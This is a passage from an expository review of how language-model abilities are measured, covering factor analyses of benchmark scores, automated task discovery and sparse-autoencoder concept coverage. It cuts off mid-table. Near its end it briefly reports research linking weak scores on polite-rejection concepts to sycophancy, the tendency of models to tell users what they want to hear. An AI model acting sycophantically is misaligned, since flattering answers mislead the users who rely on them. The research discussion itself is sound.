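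If every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, the main component must have weights of the same sign on all of them. Finding such weights therefore adds little evidence for a general factor beyond the correlations themselves, and it does not explain why the scores rise together.

The next component was only borderline in a parallel analysis. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
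|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores highly on this component if it is good at carrying out tasks with software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 at the top, and Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI. They included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component does not measure overall strength.

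Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger table partly supports this. Four of the five highest-scoring models on their smaller component were also versions of Claude, and competition mathematics was again at the opposite end. But agentic search, in which a model looks for information over many steps, was also at the mathematics end, whereas Epoch AI's agentic benchmarks were all at the Claude end.

Release dates may explain some of the pattern. The Claude models at the top of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's component were from 2024 and 2025, while the benchmarks at the opposite end included two mathematics contests from 2026. Many of these models' scores on those benchmarks were probably estimates. Checking models released in the same few months, with no missing scores, would show whether the developer or the date matters more.

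### An index with four axes

A four-axis extension of the Epoch index appeared in September 2026. Its developers had added groups of people to the table, from average adults to committees of experts, and a single scale could not fit their scores. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance. Many models score higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

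The extension uses the multidimensional formula in which one ability can make up for another, but applies it to whole benchmark scores. Only 6% of the cells in the table had a score, or about six scores per test-taker on average. With so little data, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes.

The developers therefore built in two assumptions. They required some groups of people to be at least as good as others on every axis, for example a committee of experts compared with a single expert. They also made it likely, though not certain, that each release in a model family improves on the previous one. With only the ordering of people, the runs still disagreed about the axes. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four:

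- Fluid intelligence, which abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI define most clearly.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, with benchmarks such as GPQA and FrontierMath.
- Agentic capabilities, from benchmarks in which a model works through long tasks.
- Legacy question answering, from older benchmarks on which most models already score around 90%.

The legacy axis may reflect the age of the tests more than any ability. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no scores from models released after mid-2024, so newer models' positions on it come from the assumptions.

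The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, raising their total log-probability by about 1,000 (standard error 33). It also beat a four-axis version without the assumptions by 107 (standard error 18). A three-axis version did worse by 191, and its runs split again. These results are strong evidence that a table of models and people needs more than one axis, but weaker evidence that the differences among models alone require four, since the people were included for their very different profiles.

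Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, mainly lower on the agentic axis, and also moved 18 older or smaller models on that axis. In these four runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence, while in the other six they were probably above. Both sets of runs described the scores equally well, and the leading models' positions hardly differed between them. The uncertainty was about the people, whose positions on the agentic axis were based on only a handful of scores.

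## What an extracted factor stands for

Factor analysis finds patterns in how models differ, but it does not identify what causes them. When an analyst calls a factor "reasoning", the name is a hypothesis about why some models score higher than others on certain benchmarks. Differences in model size, release date or the skills developers chose to work on could each produce the same factor. The factors also depend on the choice of axes.

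### Rotation

For all the benchmarks together, the factor model is

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores, L the table of loadings, f the model's levels on the factors and e the errors. Take any square matrix R that has an inverse. Because R and R⁻¹ cancel,

x = (LR)(R⁻¹f) + e

predicts exactly the same scores from different loadings and different levels.

In the earlier example with a mathematics benchmark and a language benchmark, a general ability and a lean towards mathematics explained the scores as well as separate mathematical and language abilities did. Suppose model P is one unit above average on both general ability and the lean. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the second description:

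| | General ability | Lean towards mathematics | Mathematical ability | Language ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's level | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Share of explained variance | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |

Under both descriptions, P should score 1.1 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.5 in language. One observer could call P a generally able model that is stronger in mathematics, and another could call it a mathematics specialist with average language ability, but both would expect the same scores.

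Rotating the factors can change how dominant one of them looks, unless the analyst fixes the axes by a rule, such as making the first factor as large as possible. If one study reports a factor that explains 88% of the shared variance and another reports two factors that explain 50% each, both may be describing the same data.

### Abilities that produce no factor

A factor can only reflect an ability that varies between the models in the table, so an ability that every model lacks does not produce one. Neither does an ability that every model has to about the same degree. Suppose 20 recent models all score between 96% and 98% on spelling tests. The small differences are mostly noise, so no spelling factor appears. Adding ten old models that spell badly may well produce one, even though the first 20 models have not changed.

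The ADeLe Team, who prefer to define abilities before looking at scores, use this point to explain why Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, and Epoch AI found two components. The population of models changed between studies, and none of the studies had a wide enough range of tests. Psychologists have an easier task because the structure of human abilities is fairly stable, and they have spent decades widening the range of their tests.

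That explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by running one method on several populations. The studies also used different rules to decide how many factors to keep, and Maimon and colleagues might have reported fewer than eight under a stricter rule.

The ADeLe Team also calls it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities while describing them as "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some tasks and bad at others. The two claims are compatible if the number of factors is the number of ways in which models differ. If every model were good at exams and bad at counting objects in pictures, each would be jagged, but no factor would reflect that contrast because all the models would share it.

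### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. David Krakauer discusses this idea in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where he distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical regularity from general intelligence as the cause of that regularity.

Scores on different benchmarks can all correlate positively even if no general ability causes the correlations. Suppose models can have any of 100 small skills, each independent of the others, and each of ten benchmarks depends equally on 60 of these skills, picked at random. Two benchmarks will share about 36 skills, so the correlation between their scores will be about 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component will then explain about 64% of the variance, close to the 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac's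 general factor explained in real scores. In this example, a model with a high level on the component has more of the small skills, not a general ability.

### Model size

Kearns tested whether a dominant factor might merely track model size, using the results of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, on 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained, and it had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. A logistic curve based on the number of parameters predicted 47% of the variation in models' levels on this factor.

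Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model, which lets size influence the factors and converts the scores to a log-odds scale that allows for guessing. Two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one, and Kearns concluded that it had been an illusory proxy for size. But the thesis also reports a version with the new scale and without size, in which the dominant factor had already split.

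| Scale of the scores | Does the model include size? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | No | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds, allowing for guessing | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds, allowing for guessing | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The split therefore appeared with the change of scale, and adding size barely affected it. Rotating the axes may also have contributed, since rotation alone can divide a dominant factor in two. The structured model's three main factors were still related to size, which predicted 38%, 55% and 42% of their variation.

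A simpler calculation in the thesis better shows how much model size matters. Kearns predicted each subtask score from size and kept only the part that size did not predict. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the share of variation along the strongest dimension fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains some of what the scores have in common, but most of the common dimension remains after its effect is removed. Part of the remainder could still come from training scale, because models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

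A factor could correlate perfectly with model size and still measure a real ability. Age helps children build vocabulary, for example, but vocabulary is still an ability distinct from age. A larger network might likewise have more of a general ability that raises its scores, and controlling for size would then remove much of the variation in that ability. To tell whether the factor measures an ability or only size, researchers would need to find models of the same size that differ in the supposed ability and show that the factor predicts something new about them.

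Kearns compared the structured model's predictions with those of a model based on principal components. Each model estimated abilities from 18 subtasks and predicted the best fifth of scores on the remaining one. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the other model, and it did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the total improvement came from one subtask, which involves working out when a person could have been free to go somewhere.

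The structured model's three main factors have a plausible interpretation. One loads on counting and simple parsing, another on logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third on following a sequence of changes. But the factors also begin to rise at different model sizes, so they may partly reflect how difficult the tasks are. Tasks that only the largest models can do tend to correlate with one another because the smaller models fail them all.

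### Shared base models and contributors

Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are related because developers take somebody else's base model and fine-tune it, compress it or merge it with another. A thousand such entries contain much less information than a thousand independently trained models would.

Suppose a leaderboard has 500 variants of base model A and 500 of base model B. A's variants average 4 points more than B's in both mathematics and coding. Within each family, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 1 point, and mathematics scores don't predict coding scores. Across all 1,000 entries, the correlation between the two subjects is 0.8. An analyst might infer a strong common ability from this correlation, but it comes entirely from the one difference between A's family and B's.

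Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined relationships of this kind among more than 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard. They had the models' answers to items from six benchmarks, and they compared six possible factor structures on many random samples of the items. They preferred a structure in which the log-odds of a correct answer to an item in benchmark k are

log-odds = a·g + c·sₖ − b

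Here g is the model's level on a general factor and sₖ its level on a factor specific to that benchmark. The item's loadings on the two factors are a and c, and b is its difficulty. These are the results for three of the six structures:

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated factors for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
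| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor and benchmark-specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The general factor helps explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Once each benchmark has its own factor, adding the general factor does not improve predictions of held-out answers, because the six separate factors can carry the same information.

A good fit did not show that the specific factors were abilities either. Hardy and colleagues refitted the structures after shuffling items between benchmarks, so that a group labelled "mathematics" could contain science questions and logic puzzles. The more flexible structures still fitted well. A researcher who reported only the original fit could easily have taken it as confirmation of a mathematics factor. Some pairs of items also stayed correlated under every structure, which suggests common influences that none of the factors represent.

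Much of the variation between scores was unrelated to what the factors were named for. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. The contributor, which is the source listed for an entry in the leaderboard's records, accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for its type of tuning or deployment. Contributors accounted for about 15% of the variance that remained after excluding benchmark difficulty, which affects every model.

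Contributors may differ in their training data, computing power and record-keeping, and the category combines all of these, so those figures do not measure how much a contributor's identity affects a model. Some of the category's 9% may therefore be real differences in ability between models from different organisations.

Hardy and colleagues ranked more than 4,000 models by the general factor after allowing for size, tuning and contributor. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there. The broader order changed much less. About 90% of the models in the top tenth remained in it, and the rank correlation between the old and new lists was 0.86.

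The new order is not necessarily more accurate. It ranks models on what the six benchmarks have in common, so a model that ranked high because it was excellent at following instructions could fall even if it deserved its scores. The method also moves each estimate towards what is typical for a model of that size, tuning and contributor, so two models with identical answers can get different ranks. The change does show that which models come near the top depends heavily on the quantity the analyst ranks.

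The general factor rose by about one unit for each tenfold increase in parameters. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, hardly changed with size but was 1.8 units higher in entries that used a chat format associated with instruction tuning. This is consistent with the factor representing a skill that developers train separately. The same entries were about one unit lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between the two skills, but the MuSR estimate was much less stable, and the chat format may suit MuSR's multiple-choice questions less well.

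### From correlated factors to causes

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* investigates which abilities cause which, using the scores of more than 1,500 models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. A good base model could raise two abilities in its descendants and make it look as if one had raised the other, so the researchers treated the base model as a common cause and controlled for it. They found a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

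This result depends on some strong assumptions: that benchmark scores are weighted sums of a few hidden abilities, that these abilities affect one another linearly, and that the base model accounts for the important common causes. A popular fine-tuning dataset containing both instructions and mathematics problems could break the last assumption, since variants trained on it would improve at following instructions and at mathematics without either skill causing the other.

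The scoring method could also produce the last link in the chain. If a mathematics benchmark accepts only answers in a certain form, better instruction-following will raise the score even when the mathematics has not improved. To test this, an experimenter could fine-tune a model only on following instructions and then grade its mathematics answers without regard to format. If the proposed chain is right, those answers should improve, while training on mathematics alone should leave instruction-following roughly unchanged.

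### Release dates

Benchmark scores can correlate without any common ability when the models have a wide range of release dates. Suppose developers steadily improved mathematics and translation through unrelated work. Models from 2020 would be bad at both, and models from 2025 would be good at both. The scores would correlate strongly across all the models, even if skill at one did not predict skill at the other among models released in the same month.

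In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer tested how much release dates contributed to the component that explained 90% of the variance in his scores. For each of the five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time, then repeated the analysis on each model's distance above or below the line. The component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Release dates therefore strengthened the common dimension but did not fully account for it.

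Krakauer also analysed models from two short periods separately, since the trend should matter little within each. The component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers specialising after they had all followed much the same recipe.

That conclusion needs more data, because each period has only seven models and he did not test whether the difference between the percentages could be chance. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together and noise makes up more of the remaining variation. This would weaken the common component even if models were not specialising. A later period seemed to show a second factor, but it had only four models. No second factor exceeded what random tables produce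 in any sample large enough to test.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that skills trade off against each other. But the subtraction makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. If a teacher subtracts a student's average from each of that student's marks, any mark above the average has to be balanced by others below it. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally to the component and have similar variation left over, the average correlation has to be close to −0.25 whether or not any skills trade off.

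The subtraction does not determine which pairs stay positively correlated, so that pattern is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. Krakauer interprets these pairs as reasoning and execution. When he analysed the two periods separately, the correlation between competition mathematics and science was 0.92 in the earlier period and 0.13 in the later one, so at least this pair may depend on which models he included.

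A single model could also change the direction of the common component. Adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer describes as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. The two directions were still nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.994 (1 would mean no change). Removing the same model from the full sample turned the component by 5.6 degrees, so the shift may have more to do with DeepSeek V3 than with a new era.

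### Giving every model the same preparation

Statistical corrections can only adjust for recorded differences, and companies rarely disclose how much they trained their models for a type of test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, dealt with this by fine-tuning a copy of each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned copies.

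| | Tested as released | Tested after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| Variance explained by the second component | 13% | 7% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

At a τ of 0.52, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, and at 0.76 they do so for about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that essentially one dimension governs how well models can do after preparation, and suggest that the extra dimensions in ordinary scores may reflect unequal exposure to similar tasks during training.

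The experiment supports that interpretation better than a correlation could, because it changed the preparation while keeping the models and benchmarks the same. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which would produce a large first component with either preparation. But that range was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain the first component's rise from 70% to 86%.

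The fine-tuning may have taught some models skills they lacked, in which case the single dimension describes how well models learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore call it "model potential". It does seem to reflect something present before the fine-tuning. Ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning gave much the same order as ranking them by their benchmark scores afterwards (average τ of 0.78). The first component was also higher for models whose original training used more computation.

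The choice of benchmarks limits how far this result extends. Most were multiple-choice tests, and none involved long tasks with software tools, the kind on which Epoch AI found the Claude models unusual. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Including tasks on which models improve little after brief fine-tuning might have produced another dimension.

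### One deep ability or many trained ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a developer can improve a model only by raising one underlying ability, which improves everything else too. In the contingent explanation, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on many at once.

The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo became better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

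The two worlds differ in what should happen when somebody intervenes or tests something new.

| Intervention or new evidence | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model on one skill | If the skill improves, unrelated skills improve too | Only that skill and close relatives improve |
| A developer neglects one skill | It keeps improving with the rest | It falls behind |
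| Models take a test of something no developer has trained | They rank as they do on the general dimension | The general dimension predicts little |

Epoch AI links the Claude component to Anthropic's known emphasis on software tasks, and suggests that advanced mathematics lagged because it received less attention. That would fit the contingent world, in which each skill needs its own training, although the vision tests at the component's other end may reflect separate technical limits. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training tasks for particular industries. This spending would make sense in the contingent world, but also in the deep world if training on one industry's tasks made models better at those of another.

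The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that both explanations may be partly true. Differences in preparation made models look more varied than they did after equal training, as one would expect if developers had trained many skills separately. But models that learned one task well also tended to learn the others well, which suggests that their original training had given them something useful across tasks. Rabern and colleagues' small model is a clearer example of separate skills, since it learned to translate sentences into logic without getting any better at building countermodels.

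Epoch AI proposes testing models on a new benchmark of something no model has been trained to do. This test is subject to a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention. Those benchmarks could make the general dimension look less predictive than it is.

A weak correlation on the new benchmark would be ambiguous if nearly every model failed it, since scores close to zero have little variation to predict. A strong correlation would mean less if the sample ran from tiny old models to huge new ones, because model size and release date could produce it whatever the factor stands for. The correlation would be most informative among models of similar size and age whose scores on the new benchmark are well spread out.

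The two possibilities also lead to different forecasts. Epoch AI expects that if abilities are mostly contingent, broad progress will continue only while developers can keep paying for data and computation separately in each area. A model's high score on the general dimension would then be a poor reason to expect success at a task if nobody had paid to improve performance on it.

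## Finding abilities that no benchmark covers

A factor model can only regroup the variation among tasks already in the table. An ability that affects none of those tasks can't be detected from the scores, however many models the analyst adds.

Two imaginary models, R and S, have identical scores on three benchmarks. Every benchmark puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but real users sometimes forget to say how long a meeting will last. When that happens, R usually notices and asks, while S usually makes up a length.

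| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 80% | 80% |
| Scheduling puzzles | 74% | 74% |
| Seating plans | 70% | 70% |
| Scheduling requests with a detail missing (never tested) | 90% | 10% |

Any factor model fitted to the first three rows must put R and S at the same level on every factor. The ability to notice missing information has a loading of zero on all three benchmarks, so how much of it a language model has doesn't affect its scores.

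Because abilities often go together, an evaluator might be able to partly predict the last row from the others. But if noticing missing details correlated at 0.7 with the general factor across many models, 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the variation would still be unexplained. To learn the correlation, someone would also have to think of testing models on incomplete requests, and then test some.

### One model writing tests for another

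Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, leave the thinking to a language model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles. The method keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and then repeats four steps:

1. The scientist reads a sample of the archive and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short program. The program contains two versions of the task, the instructions and a scoring rule. The rule either checks the answer directly or passes it to a GPT-4o judge.
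2. The scientist sees how the subject does on the task and can revise it over several rounds, to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. A text-similarity search finds the five closest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the proposal and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task five times, reasoning before each answer. A success rate of at least 60% counts as a success. The task then joins the archive, with its result.

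With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups. About one in five proposals still passed the novelty check at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

Some of the failures were on very simple tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left out the last step. The successes included a riddle about gravity, the rules of a new card game and a long logic puzzle about five houses. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, failed to rotate a three-by-three grid and repeated itself endlessly on a puzzle like the one about the houses.

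Three shorter runs with different random seeds produced a similar spread of tasks, which Lu and colleagues call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. However, the spread may depend more on the scientist than on the subject. The broad categories hardly changed when GPT-4o wrote tasks for Llama3-8B instead of for itself, but they changed a great deal when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o. Many of Claude's tasks were about quantum biology and invented languages. An ability that no scientist model writes a task for would stay hidden, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

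### Errors in the archive

Lu and colleagues paid people experienced with language models to check GPT-4o's tasks and answers. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Measured against the reviewers' judgments, the automatic scoring had an F1 score of 0.86, which combines precision (the share of answers it passed that reviewers also passed) and recall (the share of answers reviewers passed that it also passed).

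The F1 of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were right. A judge that passed every answer would get an F1 of 0.67 if half were right, and 0.92 if 85% were. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 figures as class-balanced, so 0.67 is probably the fair baseline, which would make 0.86 respectable.

The automatic judge and the human reviewers agreed least on the hardest tasks. The reviewers passed far fewer answers as the tasks got harder, while the judge's pass rate stayed about the same. Some of these disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes, since they had at most two minutes per task. But a surprising ability is most likely to show on hard tasks, and a lenient judge distorts the results most there. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 very hard tasks. If the judge passes 9 of the correct answers and 27 of the 90 wrong ones, only a quarter of the answers it passes are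 correct.

Differences in scoring may also explain some of the gaps between groups of tasks. These are some of GPT-4o's automatic success rates:

| Group | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and drafting legal texts | 41 | 100% |
| Writing and adapting recipes | 32 | 100% |
| Scientific hypotheses and experiment design | 69 | 98.6% |
| Spatial manipulation and navigation | 51 | 74.5% |
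| Solving and creating puzzles | 104 | 70.2% |
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |

GPT-4o may be better at law than at mathematics, but the gap in its scores may also come from how the tasks were graded. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, while a contract's score depends on the judge's opinion, and the judge here was GPT-4o itself. The gap might have been much smaller if a lawyer had graded the contracts.

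Several of the published examples are doubtful too. Lu and colleagues describe the puzzle about the houses as a new 17-clue variant that they could not find online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues, which match those of the classic "zebra puzzle", in print since the 1960s. GPT-4o may have reproduced the answer from its training data.

In another success, presented as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, GPT-4o was asked to describe an object from its front, side and top views. The front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7 units, but the side view shows a height of 5. GPT-4o didn't mention the contradiction. It described a plain pyramid, whose front view would have no square.

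In three of the four examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist, the answer does not match the prompt. One prompt asks for a cipher made of colour words, but the answer uses animals, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow instructions. Another prompt is about the constructed language Lojban, but the answer discusses another, Ithkuil, and still counts as a success. Every task has two versions, so the answers were most likely paired with the wrong version. If so, GPT-4o may have had no trouble with the colour cipher.

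The loop selects for novelty automatically, but Lu and colleagues had to pick out the surprising results by hand. The paid reviewers found about 37% of results surprising, which was too many to be useful, and the model's own predictions of what would surprise people were unreliable. The examples were therefore chosen from more than a thousand tasks, and the most striking results are probably partly due to error, like the largest gap in a table of scores.

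### Looking for concepts inside the model

A second method starts from what a model represents internally. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of components, only a few of which are active at once. Many components respond to something recognisable, such as football or addition signs, so researchers call them concepts. A language model labels each concept using the passages that activate it most.

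Let sᵢ be a concept's average activation per token (a word or part of a word) in item i of a benchmark, and mᵢ the model's score on that item, from 0 to 1. The method computes two numbers for each concept:

coverage = Σsᵢ ÷ (the average of Σsᵢ over all concepts)

performance = Σmᵢsᵢ ÷ Σsᵢ

A coverage of 1 means the concept is as active in the benchmark as the average concept. Performance is the model's average score on the items, weighted by how active the concept is in each item. Suppose a benchmark has four items, and a concept for lengths of time has activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0. If the model gets only the first item wrong, it scores 75% on the benchmark but (0 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 25% on the concept.

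Bohacek and colleagues then average each number over several benchmarks, giving every benchmark equal weight. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and bias, and found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, had practically no coverage. One was labeled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which is close to the ability that separates R from S. Others concerned legal compliance and explaining the model's own limitations. The concepts with the most coverage included one for English football, especially the Manchester teams.

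Individual benchmarks left out much more. Nine of the ten missed at least 30% of the concepts, and the exception was a factuality test called Vectara. Most of these omissions are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't have to cover football. A language model classified between 5% and 35% of the concepts as relevant to each benchmark. But some omissions look like faults. The reasoning benchmark AGI Eval, for example, lacked a concept labelled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

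A concept that no benchmark covers has no performance score, because there are no test items to average. Finding such a concept suggests what to test next, but not whether the model would do well.

### Known weaknesses as a check

Where the benchmarks do activate a concept, a low performance score may indicate a weakness. Bohacek and colleagues checked whether the method would find weaknesses that other researchers had already reported. Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included some about time, palindromes and addition. Politely rejecting requests was also among the lowest, while concepts about being helpful or positive towards the user scored well. Bohacek and colleagues connect this contrast to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

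The check is encouraging but fairly weak. The dictionary has more than 45,000 concepts, so a search through the lowest scores is likely to find something that matches a known weakness. A stricter check would list the known weaknesses first and count how many the method missed. Qwen3-4B also did badly on time-related words, which gives the result for time some support, but "Months of the year" was among the best concepts for Mistral 7B.

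A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability named in the label. The concept may be active mainly in difficult questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. In the four-item example, a recipe concept with the same activations as the time concept would also score 25%, and we couldn't tell from the formula which of them, if either, caused the mistake.

The result for polite rejection is also limited because the score for that concept is still the benchmark's own score. If the concept is active in a mathematics question, the model gets credit for a correct answer, regardless of how well it would refuse an improper request. Showing that Llama is bad at refusing would require tasks graded on how well the model refuses.

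Labels can also be wrong. One of Llama 3.1 8B's worst concepts was labelled as adjusting the contrast of images, although the model works only with text. Bohacek and colleagues looked at the passages that activated it and found image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. For a DeepSeek model, the concepts supposedly missing from all ten benchmarks included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", yet two of the ten are mathematics benchmarks. That concept is presumably much narrower than its label.

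The method depends on the model's dictionary, just as factor analysis depends on the table. A concept cannot appear among the gaps if the model does not represent it internally or the autoencoder fails to pick it up. Analysing Llama with the dictionary of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, gave similar broad themes but not the same concepts.

After Qwen3-4B scored low on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without names and three times with them. They call this direct evidence of a real weakness.

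A difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time by chance, and the experiment used only one problem. The people in the first version also had no names, so the second version both added names and made them foreign. Comparing Omar and Mahmoud with Peter and John would show whether the difficulty comes from foreign names or from names in general.

### Untested topics and untested abilities

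Bohacek and colleagues also found that MMLU's coverage was close to zero for two combinations of concepts that suggested the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis. They searched the questions and confirmed that MMLU has none about either. MMLU probably still tests the abilities these topics require, because it has plenty of other history questions, and a model that answers those well would probably answer questions about the missile crisis well too.

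R and S differ on the opposite kind of case. An incomplete scheduling request involves the same meetings and rooms as the benchmark puzzles, but it requires an ability that none of the puzzles require. A search for missing topics could easily overlook this ability.

For other omissions, it is harder to tell whether the benchmark misses a separate ability. SWE-bench draws on twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool. Fixing a compiler may take the same programming skill as fixing a website, or it may take knowledge and habits that work on the twelve projects doesn't require.

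A large archive of new tasks may cover only a few abilities. In Automated Capability Discovery, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's archive has 2,873 tasks, and more than 600 of them are in groups with "quantum" in the name, including quantum-inspired linguistics, music and storytelling. GPT-4o judged each one to be new, but the ability to write plausible proposals might be enough for most of them. Running many models on the archive would help show how many abilities it covers, because some models should rank differently on tasks that need different abilities.

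## Testing a suspected ability

A gap, a factor or an archive of invented tasks can suggest that a model has a certain ability. Checking the suggestion takes new evidence, which an evaluator can collect in six steps:

1. State the suspected ability and its rivals precisely enough that each could turn out to be wrong. This rules out a claim so vague that any result would fit it.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts. This rules out tests whose result would be the same whichever explanation was true.
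3. Build new items that vary one demand at a time. This rules out memorised answers, as well as differences in wording, format and topic.
4. Fix the analysis before seeing any results. This rules out picking whichever comparison or scale happens to favour the claim.
5. Test on items and models that played no part in suggesting the ability. This rules out a pattern that was only luck in the original scores.
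6. Intervene by supplying or removing the ability. This rules out an ability that merely accompanies the real cause of the gap.

### Why P might lead on word problems

Model P scored 80% on the word problems and model Q scored 71%. Suppose an evaluator suspects that P is better at arithmetic, meaning that it makes fewer mistakes in working out a sum once it knows which sum to do. These are the predictions of that claim and four rivals:

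| Explanation for P's lead | Larger numbers | Longer stories, same numbers | Sums without a story | Calculator supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better arithmetic | Lead grows | Little change | P leads | Lead shrinks |
| Better reading | Little change | Lead grows | No lead | Lead remains |
| Fewer mistakes of every kind | Lead grows | Lead grows | P leads | Part of the lead remains |
| Memorised problems | Lead disappears | Lead disappears | No lead | Lead remains on the old problems |
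| A format that suits P | Little change | Little change | Depends on the format | Lead remains |

If a model is better at arithmetic or makes fewer mistakes of every kind, its lead should grow when word problems use larger numbers. Only a generally more careful model should also increase its lead when the stories are longer, so testing both changes would distinguish the two explanations.

### New items for P and Q

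The evaluator writes problems such as "A baker packs 6 boxes of 8 rolls and sells 15 rolls. How many are left?" Another version has 67 boxes of 84 rolls, with 1,519 rolls sold. A third uses the original numbers but adds several sentences about the bakery. The model always answers with a single number.

Hard items can widen any lead, so the longer stories should be about as hard as the larger numbers. The evaluator can adjust their length using a group of other models, much as the Chapmans matched their tests. These are some imaginary results:

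| Version | P | Q | P's lead in points | P's lead in log-odds |
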